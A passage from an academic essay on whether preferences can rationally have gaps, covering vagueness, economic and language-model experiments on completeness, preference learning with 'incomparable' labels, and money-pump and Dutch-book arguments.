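The vagueness view also has an advantage with gambles, which doesn't rely on the collapsing principle. Mira prefers a coin toss between two trades to keeping what she has, although she doesn't definitely prefer either trade to keeping it. But on every way of making her preferences precise, she prefers one of the trades. She can therefore satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. If her preferences had gaps, she would have to give up at least one of those principles or stop averaging.

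The two views imply different verdicts on the same series of choices. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, but the choice between careers works equally well. On Monday a woman can have A+ or B, and she takes B. On Tuesday she can keep B or switch to A, and she switches. She ends up with A when she could have had A+. Neither choice went against a preference if her preferences have gaps, but at least one did if they are indeterminate. Her first choice was a mistake if love has a weight below about 0.524, and her second was a mistake if it has a weight above 0.5. Every weight in the range meets at least one of these conditions.

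Broome counts this in favour of vagueness, because the person does seem to have made a mistake somewhere. Chang counts it against vagueness, because she thinks a person facing a hard choice may change the direction of her life, even if she loses something by it. A theory on which such a change is always a mistake is, in Chang's view, wrong about what hard choices are for. Her view is more persuasive when someone has found a new commitment than when she has merely drifted from one job to another.

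Even Broome's view doesn't imply that the woman must keep B on Tuesday. Her mistake may have been to turn down A+ on Monday, and switching to A would then be a sensible way to correct it, even though A is worse than A+. Elson argues that once the first choice is irrevocable she ought not to make the second, but Broome replies that this would also forbid a person to correct a choice that was plainly wrong. So if Broome is right, a woman with indeterminate preferences may have no more guidance on Tuesday than a woman whose preferences have gaps.

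## Whether gaps can be told from indifference in the choices of people and machines

Someone who equates preferences with choices can grant that gaps are conceivable but deny that they ever affect what anyone does. That denial is a factual claim, and economists have tested it on people. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains the main obstacle. If we assume that a person's preferences are complete, we can infer them from her choices, because she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when she would choose X from the two. Without that assumption, her choice may not reflect any ranking.

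A test for gaps needs a pattern of choices that indifference wouldn't produce. Someone who is indifferent between two options will take whichever one is slightly improved, and has no reason to pay to delay the choice. Someone with a gap in her preferences may ignore the improvement, pay for more time, or keep what she already has. But people also do these things by mistake or because they don't yet know their own ranking, so a convincing test has to rule out both explanations.

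### Eliaz and Ok's condition

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed that choices from several menus can distinguish indifference from a gap. Suppose we know every option a person would accept from each menu. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with slightly better pay, and B music.

| Menu | Accepts if A and B are unranked | Accepts if indifferent between A and B |
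|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ or B | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ |

The standard theory of revealed preference relies on the weak axiom. Under this axiom, if a person accepts A from a menu that includes B, then whenever she accepts B from another menu that includes A, she must accept A too. The person with the gap violates this axiom just as she violates the condition that Sen studied, because adding A+ to the menu rules out A but not B.

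Eliaz and Ok's weaker rule compares A with everything she accepts from the menu, not just with B. It requires her to accept A only if, for each option she accepts there, she accepts A from some menu that includes that option. She never accepts A when A+ is available, so she may reject A from the full menu. She would still break the rule if she accepted either A+ or B from a menu of those two, but only A+ once A was added.

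We can tell a preference gap from indifference by replacing one option with the other. An agent might accept either A or B when those are the only options, and accept B when the alternative is A+, a slightly improved version of A, but reject A when the alternative is A+. A and B then aren't interchangeable for her, as they would be if she were indifferent between them.

This is the sweetening test restated in terms of choices, and it relies on transitivity in the same way. It can't detect a gap between two options that compare identically with every other option. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that we lose nothing by ignoring such gaps if we only want to explain choices.

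People usually choose one option without revealing which others they would have accepted. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people could pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically one with more than three ties. These results suggest that researchers can't assume that someone who accepts two options has a gap between them, although Mandler expected exact ties to be rare.

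### Paying for more time

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small amount to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sure amount of money. Because people postponed some of these choices, Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

Indifference doesn't explain why anyone would pay to wait, but uncertainty might. The flat-hunter who would pay up to $50 to find out what a balcony was worth to her had a complete ranking, with waiting at the top. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that paying to wait reveals gaps only if we assume a link between having gaps and wanting to keep one's options open. A person can also have gaps but no reason to pay for a delay, if she expects to be just as torn next week.

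*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a later experiment in which Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people pay a little to put off choosing a headset until the end. About 35% did so, and choices were more consistent than when people had to choose at once. This may be because people with gaps in their preferences choose erratically under pressure, or because some people needed more time to work out a ranking.

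Attachment to the status quo is similarly uncertain evidence of gaps in preferences. According to *Economics without Preferences*, people with gaps give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another. This would explain the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. But someone with a complete ranking of gains and losses could behave the same way because they dislike losses.

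### Choosing between two urns

Cettolin and Riedl looked for insensitivity to sweetening. They gave 55 people, mostly students, a list of 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls, coloured red or black. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour won €15. Urn A's mix was known and went from 100 winning balls to none over the list, in steps of five. Urn B's mix was unknown and stayed the same. For each choice, a participant could pick an urn or tick a box stating that she was indifferent, in which case a fair random draw picked one for her.

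Adding five winning balls to Urn A is a sweetening. If someone is indifferent between the urns when A holds 40 winning balls, she should prefer A when it holds 45. So on most theories of complete preferences, she should tick the box at most once. Someone whose probabilities of winning from Urn B run from 0.33 to 0.47 might tick it three times, when A holds 35, 40 and 45 winning balls.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who chose an obviously worse option at either end of the list, which left 35 participants. Of these, 48% ticked the box at least twice, and most of those did so in consecutive choices, as one would expect from a gap.

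They then ran two follow-ups with new participants. In one, a sure €7.50 replaced Urn B. People should still have ticked repeatedly if carelessness or closeness between the options explained the ticks, but only 10% of the 40 people in the analysis did. In the other, the prize for Urn B rose to €20, and about 60% of 38 people ticked at least twice. The ticks also moved towards choices in which Urn A held more winning balls, as they should if they reflect gaps. If utility is proportional to money, the higher prize moves the range from 0.33–0.47 to 0.44–0.63.

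But some people may have ticked the box because they wanted the random draw. On some theories of complete preferences, randomising between the urns hedges against the unknown mix in Urn B. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this explanation from gaps. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, some people randomised because of gaps and others because they had a taste for it. The 48% therefore probably includes some people with complete preferences, though it also misses anyone with a gap who picked an urn anyway.

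In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a more general mechanism. It identifies the choices compatible with broad classes of complete preferences, so any other choice reveals an inability to rank the options. Choices that conflicted with expected utility theory often conflicted with these broader classes too. The researchers attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and gaps.

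### Letting people answer "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online directly how they ranked pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their rankings, ignoring every "don't know", and use the estimate to choose a gamble for them.

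Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between "don't know" and a tie. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs or made them hard to calculate for another 200 people, and 76% of that group answered "don't know" at least once. The payoffs also differed more in unranked pairs than in tied ones, which fits the idea that gaps arise between options that are good in different ways.

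It is less clear that a "don't know" answer indicates a gap. Of the participants who gave that answer, 75% explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which is also what someone would say if she had a preference but couldn't tell what it was. Only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The experiment distinguishes gaps from indifference better than it distinguishes gaps from ignorance or vagueness.

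Unknown probabilities, which produce the gaps in Bewley's model, explain few of these answers. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the probabilities, 37% still answered "don't know" at least once. Cettolin and Riedl found that repeated ticks almost disappeared when the probabilities were known, but they used a stricter test for gaps. They treat a single tick as ordinary indifference, while Nielsen and Rigotti count a single "don't know" in 50 comparisons as a gap.

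Each participant also compared the same gambles without the options of a tie or "don't know". When people had earlier stated a preference, they now reversed it 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps people aren't aware of, which would bring the share of people with gaps to 98%. They support this by showing that people reversed more often on comparisons where others more often answered "don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8.

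Noise could explain the reversals just as well, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge. If participants gave the wrong answer 8% of the time, two independent answers would disagree about 15% of the time. Participants do seem to make such mistakes. When one gamble paid more whatever the word was, they failed to rank it higher 11% of the time. They would probably also make more mistakes on harder comparisons, which would explain the correlation. So the 98% figure is a poor estimate of how many people have gaps.

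Other methods give very different figures. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of people who reported being undecided ranged from about 10% in early experiments with an "I do not know" option to 87% in an experiment where people could mark the prices at which they were unsure.

### Why ordinary choices reveal so little

Researchers often have to work with choices people have already made. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show that if researchers can't set the menus, testing whether choices fit incomplete preferences is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

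If we see only the one option that a person takes from each menu, her choices can't be evidence against gaps, because someone with no preferences at all could have made the same choices. Knowing what she rejects helps, but the evidence may still be ambiguous. In the career example, if she would accept A+ or B from the full menu but not A, she must prefer one of them to A, and we can't tell which without seeing her choose from pairs. Ten rejections with two possible explanations each give 1,024 combinations to check. If her preferences are complete, she must prefer everything she accepts to everything she rejects, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

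Cajueiro and Ribeiro developed tests for cases where a researcher sees only some of the options a person would accept, and used them to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing experiments. Any choices that fit a complete ranking also fit the incomplete model, so the incomplete model always fits at least as well. A better fit is evidence of gaps only if the improvement is larger than the model's extra flexibility would produce by itself.

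### Decisiveness in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of emerging completeness. Cycles were also rarer in larger models, occurring in less than 1% of sampled trios for the largest.

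Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness only a proxy for completeness, and it is a weak one. An agent indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but the lowest possible score, while an agent with many gaps could score highly if it always settled each unranked pair the same way. The prompt also allows only two answers, so a model cannot report a gap.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility scale to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

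P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This formula can fit the answers we would expect from a gap. Suppose A has an average of 0 and A+ an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose A+ over A 99% of the time, but B over A and A+ over B only 54% of the time each. A small improvement makes A+ clearly better than A and has little effect on the comparison with B. The formula treats this as noise in the value of B, so even a perfect fit wouldn't rule out gaps.

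Researchers could look for this pattern in forced choices by repeatedly testing models on slightly improved options, but they would still need to rule out noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) illustrates how often choices can be consistent without being decisive. It tested five models on 60 sets of choices between moral principles. In 36 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, but only 8 met a stricter test that required the model to favour the higher-ranked principle about nine times in ten.

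### Tests that allow a third answer

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To test completeness, they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then repeated each question with the options in a different order. The sample prompts allow the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". A model violates completeness if its choice changes with the order or if it calls the options incomparable.

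This test can go wrong in both directions. A model that is indifferent but tends to choose the first option has complete preferences but still fails the test. A model with a gap in its preferences may follow the instructions, answer "Indifferent" both times, and seem to pass. That answer can also be unreliable. In one transcript, a model was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It concluded in its reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't actually choose, but then answered $30.

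Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. This may partly be because the models were following instructions, since the prompts for continuity and independence told them to maximise their monetary gain. Models that reason also showed a reversed endowment effect, so they lacked the attachment to the status quo that might reveal gaps in people's preferences, though a model could have gaps without it.

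Some tests use "completeness" to mean something other than complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "menu completeness" to mean that a model always answers with one of the options on the menu. A model could do this without ranking any of them.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reviews tests in which language models divide a budget between goods. In one, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, where a score of 1 means that some utility function would produce all the choices. An agent with gaps in its preferences could also score 1 if it always used the same weights to choose between options it has not ranked. Andrews proposes training models to meet such consistency conditions by penalising violations. A high score after that training would be weak evidence that the model had ranked the goods for any reason other than the penalties.

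### Learning from "incomparable" labels

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score r and assumes that a person picks X over Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

A model that gives each item a single score ranks every pair, so it can't represent a gap. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people label two items as incomparable when neither dominates the other. They adapt the Bradley–Terry model to use these labels and infer several scores for each item. In the career example, separate scores for money and love of the work would explain why a person ranks A+ above A but labels both as incomparable with B.

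Learning several scores is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with multiple objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a training loss that is convex in the differences between scores. A convex function has no separate valleys where a search for the lowest point could get stuck. An "incomparable" label can create such valleys. It fits equally well if law is ahead by 5 on money and behind by 5 on love, or the reverse. Halfway between these possibilities, the careers are level on both scores and the person should be indifferent, so the label fits poorly. Their bound on the difference between the learned and true patterns of answers therefore includes an error that never vanishes.

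The method also depends on what people mean by "incomparable". Like Nielsen and Rigotti's "don't know", it might just mean that they haven't made up their minds. A system that has learned about a person's gaps need not have gaps itself, since its designers could make it maximise a weighted sum of the scores.

### From what people do to what they should do

People have gaps in their preferences, but they also make mistakes in logic, so having gaps doesn't settle whether gaps are rational. Models that reason before answering score better on Tak and colleagues' test, but this doesn't settle it either, because the test already assumes that an answer of "incomparable" is a violation.

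Nielsen and Rigotti found that when people had to choose, 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences they stated when they could also report a tie or answer "don't know". Forcing people to answer may therefore make them less consistent. This is a reason not to demand a ranking on the spot, but a defender of completeness can reply that a rational person would form her rankings more carefully.

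A more informative experiment would show people their own cycles and gaps, explain the axioms, and ask whether they wanted to change anything. Savage readily corrected a cycle of his own, and Gilboa and colleagues look for the same kind of reaction in their embarrassment test. If people corrected their cycles but were content to leave their gaps, there would be less reason to think they already accept completeness as a standard than to think they accept transitivity. A defender of completeness could still argue that they ought to accept it, but not by appealing to their considered reactions.

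## Whether being exploitable can show that someone is irrational

Even if the recruiter's four offers work, so that a person with a gap between law and music would have to pay a dollar she could have kept, it doesn't immediately follow that she is irrational. The classic argument against circular preferences also has two steps: people who have them are exploitable, and exploitable people are irrational. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that a person with circular preferences can be exploitable even if she looks ahead, but he denies that this alone shows that her preferences are irrational.

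The loss might bear on rationality in two ways. On the pragmatic reading, it is a bad effect of having gaps in one's preferences and so a reason to get rid of them, as the risk of a fine is a reason to renew a licence. On the diagnostic reading, it matters only as evidence of a fault the person already has, as a rash on a skin test is evidence of an allergy. The rash is trivial, and the patient has the allergy whether or not anyone tests her. But the test is useful only if people without the allergy don't get the rash. Anyone who adopts the diagnostic reading therefore has to show that a person whose attitudes are not at fault would not suffer the same loss.

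### A cost that may never arise

The obvious objection to the pragmatic reading is that few people will ever meet the recruiter. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, reports the same complaint about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss: no clever bookie both knows a person's degrees of belief and can force that person to bet. If the chance of meeting a recruiter who could take $10,000 from her is one in a million, the expected cost of her gap is one cent. Working out how much money would make up for giving up music would take more effort than that is worth to her. She could also walk away. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that anyone who sees a sneaky bookie coming can refuse to do business with him.

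A defender of the pragmatic reading could reply that money pumps occur in ordinary life without anyone setting out to exploit the person. Someone might move from law to music and back, paying to retrain each time. This makes the cost more realistic, but its size then depends on how often people with incomplete preferences behave this way. If most of them stick with what they have, as Bewley and Mandler suggest, the cost may be small.

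Even a large cost might be the wrong kind of reason. People can be rewarded or penalized for any attitude, however well or badly it fits its object. Christensen discusses an example from Patrick Maher in which a superior being offers someone eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly, perhaps by taking drugs. He has an excellent reason to take the drugs but no evidence that pigs can fly, and Christensen doesn't think the example casts doubt on the usual norms for belief. Likewise, a billionaire who paid people to have circular preferences would not make those preferences rational. So it is unclear why a recruiter who charges people for having gaps in their preferences should make the gaps irrational.

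One reply is that preferences, unlike beliefs, function to guide action, so we can judge them by how well they do that. Rabinowicz takes this thought seriously, but he finds it too extreme to count only an attitude's consequences, and he holds that we must also ask whether the attitude is well grounded. This seems right about the two careers. Raz's reason for not ranking them concerns what law and music are like, and the recruiter's offers don't change that.

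Still, the billionaire pays people just for having an attitude, whereas the recruiter gets his dollar through choices that her own preferences lead her to make. We might therefore learn something about her preferences from the loss that we would not learn from a reward. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the loss this way. Gustafsson says that his argument against circular preferences targets their structure and does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects.

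### What a Dutch book reveals

The diagnostic reading is easiest to see in a Dutch book. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and snow without rain a probability of 0.2, but gives "rain or snow" only 0.5. She would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it snows without raining. Together these pay the same as a single ticket on "rain or snow", which she would sell for 50 cents. A bookie who sells her the pair and buys the single ticket from her makes 10 cents whatever the weather.

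The ten-cent loss is trivial, but it shows that she has put two prices on the same thing. Brian Skyrms, whom Christensen quotes, described the laws of probability as conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Lewis likewise thought that a person open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

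Christensen accepts that the loss is a symptom, but he objects to locating the fault in her preferences about bets. Beliefs are connected to much besides betting. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) illustrates his point with someone who is confident that their partner loves them. They will probably bet on it at good odds, but they will also feel joy and plan to spend more time together, and none of these connections is obviously the one that makes the state a belief. Christensen adds that someone with no preferences at all would still have something wrong with her beliefs if she were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow".

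Christensen therefore holds that a degree of belief justifies, other things being equal, regarding certain odds as fair. If a person's beliefs justify regarding each of several bets as fair, and someone who knows nothing about the weather can work out that the bets together guarantee a loss, then something is wrong with the beliefs. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a conclusive proof.

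### What a gap sanctions

A money pump exploits preferences directly, so its defenders don't need to connect beliefs to bets. But they do need to say which trades a preference gap justifies. Suppose first that the person is indifferent between law and music, and also between music and law minus $1. Her attitudes then justify treating both trades as even exchanges, which implies that law is worth no more to her than law minus $1. This contradicts her preference for keeping the dollar.

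If her preferences have a gap, she has no preference against either trade, but she doesn't regard what she gives up and what she gets as worth the same. Her attitudes don't imply that law is worth the same as law minus $1, and on each of her two weightings law is worth more. So she hasn't put two prices on one thing, but has only failed to put a single price on music.

An opponent could object that if she makes both trades, her acts conflict, because she gives up law for music as though music were worth at least as much, and then gives up music as though it were worth no more than law minus $1. But this would reveal a conflict in her attitudes only if each act expressed a judgment about which job was better, and someone who picks between unranked options hasn't made one.

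### Making all the offers at once

A bookie can offer all the bets in a Dutch book at once, while the recruiter makes his offers one after another. Christensen also discusses sets of bets that are offered over time. In his example, someone thinks there is an even chance that the department will go to a Thai restaurant, and he is 90% confident that he will enjoy dinner if it does. But his policy is to lower this confidence to 80% if he learns that they are going. A bookie offers him Bets 1 and 2 now, and Bet 3 once he learns that they are going.

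| | Thai, enjoys it | Thai, doesn't enjoy it | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$20 | +$80 | No bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The diner regards each bet as fair when he makes it, and he loses $5 whatever happens. Christensen argues that if the fault is there from the start, the bookie needn't wait for Bet 3. If the diner really endorses his policy, he should plausibly regard Bet 3 as fair now, on the condition that they go to the Thai restaurant. The three bets then form an ordinary Dutch book, which shows that he endorses both 90% and 80% as the right level of confidence in the same circumstances.

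We can test a money pump in the same way, by letting the agent choose once from everything she could end up with. The recruiter's scheme fails this test. If the person with the gap is offered law and music, with and without fees, she will take one of the jobs without a fee. She pays only if he makes his offers one at a time.

Circular preferences seem harder to defend. In another paper from 2013, Gustafsson imagined the dean offering the professor all three contracts at once. Whichever one he takes, he prefers another. Levy explains that, on this view, the professor's real fault is that his preferences cannot produce a stable choice, and being exploitable is only a sign of that fault.

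Gustafsson could fairly reply that some faults appear only over time. His argument against gaps relies on decision-tree separability, which a single choice cannot test because no offers came before it. But then the recruiter's dollar is evidence against the combination of having gaps and disregarding past offers. We would need a further argument to blame the loss on the gaps.

### How strong the case against cycles is

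The argument against circular preferences also needs fewer premises. Gustafsson lists six for it and ten for the completeness argument, and the two share five. The remaining premise against circular preferences is that someone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X after some small cost. Of the five remaining premises for completeness, three are used to establish the rule of precaution.

It needs that rule because a gap does not push a person towards the loss. Someone with circular preferences pays because she strictly prefers to accept every offer. The person with the gap pays because she might otherwise make a bad choice later, between options she doesn't rank. This difference affects how each of them can protect herself. Gustafsson considers the policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He says this policy would not help someone with circular preferences, because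 she does prefer to depart. It would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. The policy of avoiding anything worse than an option one has turned down works in a similar way, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also defends a formal version of it.

Even the case against circular preferences is open to dispute. Rabinowicz points out that they can have sensible grounds. For example, they can arise when someone compares flats on price, size and location, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on most of these.

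| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | X | Y | Z |
| Size | Y | Z | X |
| Location | Z | X | Y |

A person might prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X because the first option in each pair is better on two of three criteria. In Rabinowicz's version there are a hundred options and a hundred criteria, and at every step ninety-nine criteria agree on which option is better. He calls a cycle benign if the person can still choose rationally from the whole set, perhaps because all the options in it are equally worth choosing. Someone could exploit a person with a benign cycle by repeating each offer she refuses, but Rabinowicz thinks this would not show that her preferences are irrational, and that only other arguments could.

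Levy similarly denies that preferences between pairs determine what a person prefers when she has three options. He borrows Broome's character Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If he is offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, since that would look cultured and not cowardly. Levy extends the point to people whose preferences do not depend on anything like cowardice. This is less convincing, because it is hard to see why a third option should matter to them.

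Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, agrees that the fault in circular preferences is inconsistency and not the loss of money. By transitivity, the professor who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must prefer A to B and also B to A. But Piper argues that only a series of choices can display this, because if the professor chooses once from all three contracts, he takes the one he most prefers. This argument relies on the view that choices reveal preferences, so it has little force for those who treat preferences as attitudes behind choices. More important for completeness, transitivity produces no such contradiction for someone whose preferences have a gap, such as a person who prefers law to law minus $1 and ranks neither against music.

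Arguments against other violations of transitivity need extra premises too. Mongin imagines a climber who, when moderately fit, is indifferent between Mont Blanc and a slightly lower peak, and between that peak and one lower still, but prefers Mont Blanc to the lowest. In 2010, Gustafsson proposed exploiting such a person by turning her preferences into a cycle among gambles, using the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Mongin replies that the gambles may not form a cycle. If the climber would find all three climbs equally dull when very fit and equally horrendous when unfit, she lacks the preferences needed to complete it.

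### Rational people who lose together

People can be exploited for a sure loss even if none of them is irrational. Suppose a married couple share a bank account and have different evidence about a new drug. One gives it a 0.8 chance of passing its trial, and the other gives it 0.3. A bookie sells the first a ticket that pays $1 if the drug passes, for 80 cents, and buys an identical ticket from the second for 30 cents. The couple's account ends up 50 cents lower whether or not the drug passes, though neither of them need be irrational.

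A person's beliefs at different times can conflict like the couple's. Christensen mentions how memories of trivial facts fade. Suppose a woman is certain today that she had soup for lunch, but knows that in a year she will be only 30% confident of it. She expects a bookie to come back then and offer her 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she had soup. She foresees that she would sell it and lose 70 cents. If he offers today to stay away for 50 cents, she should pay, unless she can leave herself a reminder. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers, yet nothing seems wrong with her beliefs today or with her memory being poorer in a year.

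Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, rejects Christensen and others' view that losses spread over time resemble disagreements between peers and should not count against ideal rationality. Miller argues that simultaneous Dutch books, bets over time and disagreements between peers all depend on the same kind of uncorrected error, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. If so, there is no principled reason to count only simultaneous Dutch books against an agent's rationality. This may be right about an ideal agent who never forgets anything, but it is a harsh standard to apply to the woman who had soup.

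Cases like hers show that the rule against knowingly paying for what one could have kept is plausible only for someone whose attitudes stay the same throughout. In Gustafsson's money pumps they do, and he uses this to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas a person whose preferences don't change should be able to coordinate with herself.

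This answer works better against circular preferences than against incomplete ones. The person choosing between careers has the same attitudes on Monday and Tuesday, including one weighting that favours law and another that favours music. If she acts on one weighting on Monday and the other on Tuesday, she resembles a committee whose two members take turns to decide. Both members would rather keep the dollar, so we can fault them for failing to coordinate, but it doesn't follow that they should have agreed about law and music.

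### Whether a bad sequence must contain a bad choice

The committee raises a difficulty for Rational Decomposition, the principle that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, any irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Gustafsson's rule of precaution depends on this principle. He supports it by observing that if a person violates no requirement of rationality at any point in an interval, she seems to violate none during the interval.

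A defender of preference gaps can ask why the sequence counts as irrational. Rabinowicz suggests that when we assess actions, rationality is a local requirement, not a global one. On this view, each trade can be rational even though the two together leave her worse off, and we need not judge the pair separately. If sequences instead have their own standards, it is not obvious that every failure must come from a particular moment, since a speech can be too long even if none of its sentences is.

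Gustafsson can reply that it looks plainly irrational to pay for what one could have had for free. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which trade was irrational, and without separability we could say it was the second. So Rational Decomposition supports precaution only if we also assume separability, and it gives no independent reason to think the gap is irrational.

### Whether rationality can depend on luck

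Even if the recruiter could force her to pay, he may not exist. Gustafsson answers with Preferential Invulnerability, the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation. He argues that otherwise rationality could depend on luck, since two people with the same preferences could differ in rationality only because one of them met a recruiter.

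The idea about luck supports judging the two people's preferences alike, but it doesn't settle whether those preferences are rational. Perhaps they are, and the person who meets the recruiter faces a dilemma in which she can't avoid acting irrationally. Similarly, if someone sincerely makes two promises and an accident makes it impossible to keep both, we don't conclude that she was wrong to make them. Gustafsson would object that, on this view, bad luck makes one person act irrationally while the other does not. A defender of gaps who gives this answer also has to accept that rational preferences can lead to such dilemmas, which many people will find uncomfortable.

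The principle's results also depend on what we count as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson considers an endless series of offers that each give a person more money. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a little extra. Wherever she stops, she would have done better to stop later. If rationality forbade following a plan whenever a better one was available, Preferential Invulnerability would imply that it is irrational to prefer more money to less.

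He avoids this by treating only exploitation, not every failure to take a sure benefit, as a sign of irrationality. In the endless series, she can avoid paying by turning down the first offer. He says giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a separate way. That may not justify the distinction, since losing a dollar and failing to gain one can leave her equally poor. A better reason for it is that the endless series has no best plan, so we can't reasonably blame her for not following one. The recruiter's series, however, has plans that no other plan beats, such as refusing every offer and keeping the law job.

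### From "can lose" to "must rank"

*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might be false. To get from the fact that a person with gaps can lose money to the conclusion that she must rank her options, one needs at least the following:

- Her preferences force her to take the loss, and do not merely permit it.
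- It is irrational for someone whose attitudes are stable to pay knowingly for what she could have kept.
- Preferences that would force her to do this in one possible situation are irrational in all of them.
- The fault lies in her gaps, and not in how she chooses when she has them.
- She could rationally adopt some ranking in place of each gap.

The final premise receives less attention than the others. A person with inconsistent beliefs about the weather can look at the forecast to decide which to change. Someone who thinks that neither career is better, and that they are not equally good, has nothing similar to consult. If it would be a mistake for her to rank them, then a requirement to rank them would make her irrational whether she did so or not.

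A defender of completeness can avoid this result by saying that preferences may go beyond judgements about value, as they did for the two friends who agreed about the careers but preferred different ones. Someone choosing between law and music would then be free to adopt either ranking. But the defender would still have to explain why she must adopt one when nothing about law or music favours it over the alternatives. On the pragmatic reading, the defender could say that a ranking protects her from the recruiter. That explanation isn't available on the diagnostic reading, where the loss is a symptom, so the defender would have to say what was wrong with her attitudes before the recruiter arrived.

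## Whether completeness is a matter of coherence

A defender of completeness who treats the lost dollar as a symptom will naturally say that the underlying fault is incoherence, meaning that the person's attitudes don't fit together. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats expected utility theory, which includes completeness, as a requirement on the structure of preferences. But someone who hasn't ranked law and music seems to have too few attitudes rather than conflicting ones, and it is unclear why that should count as incoherent.

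### Structural and substantive requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes substantive irrationality, a failure to respond to one's reasons, from structural irrationality, a conflict among one's attitudes. Its example of the first is someone who intends to bet her life savings on a horse race. She has strong reasons not to, even if her attitudes fit together. An example of the second is a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. People with different politics will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can all see that he shouldn't hold both.

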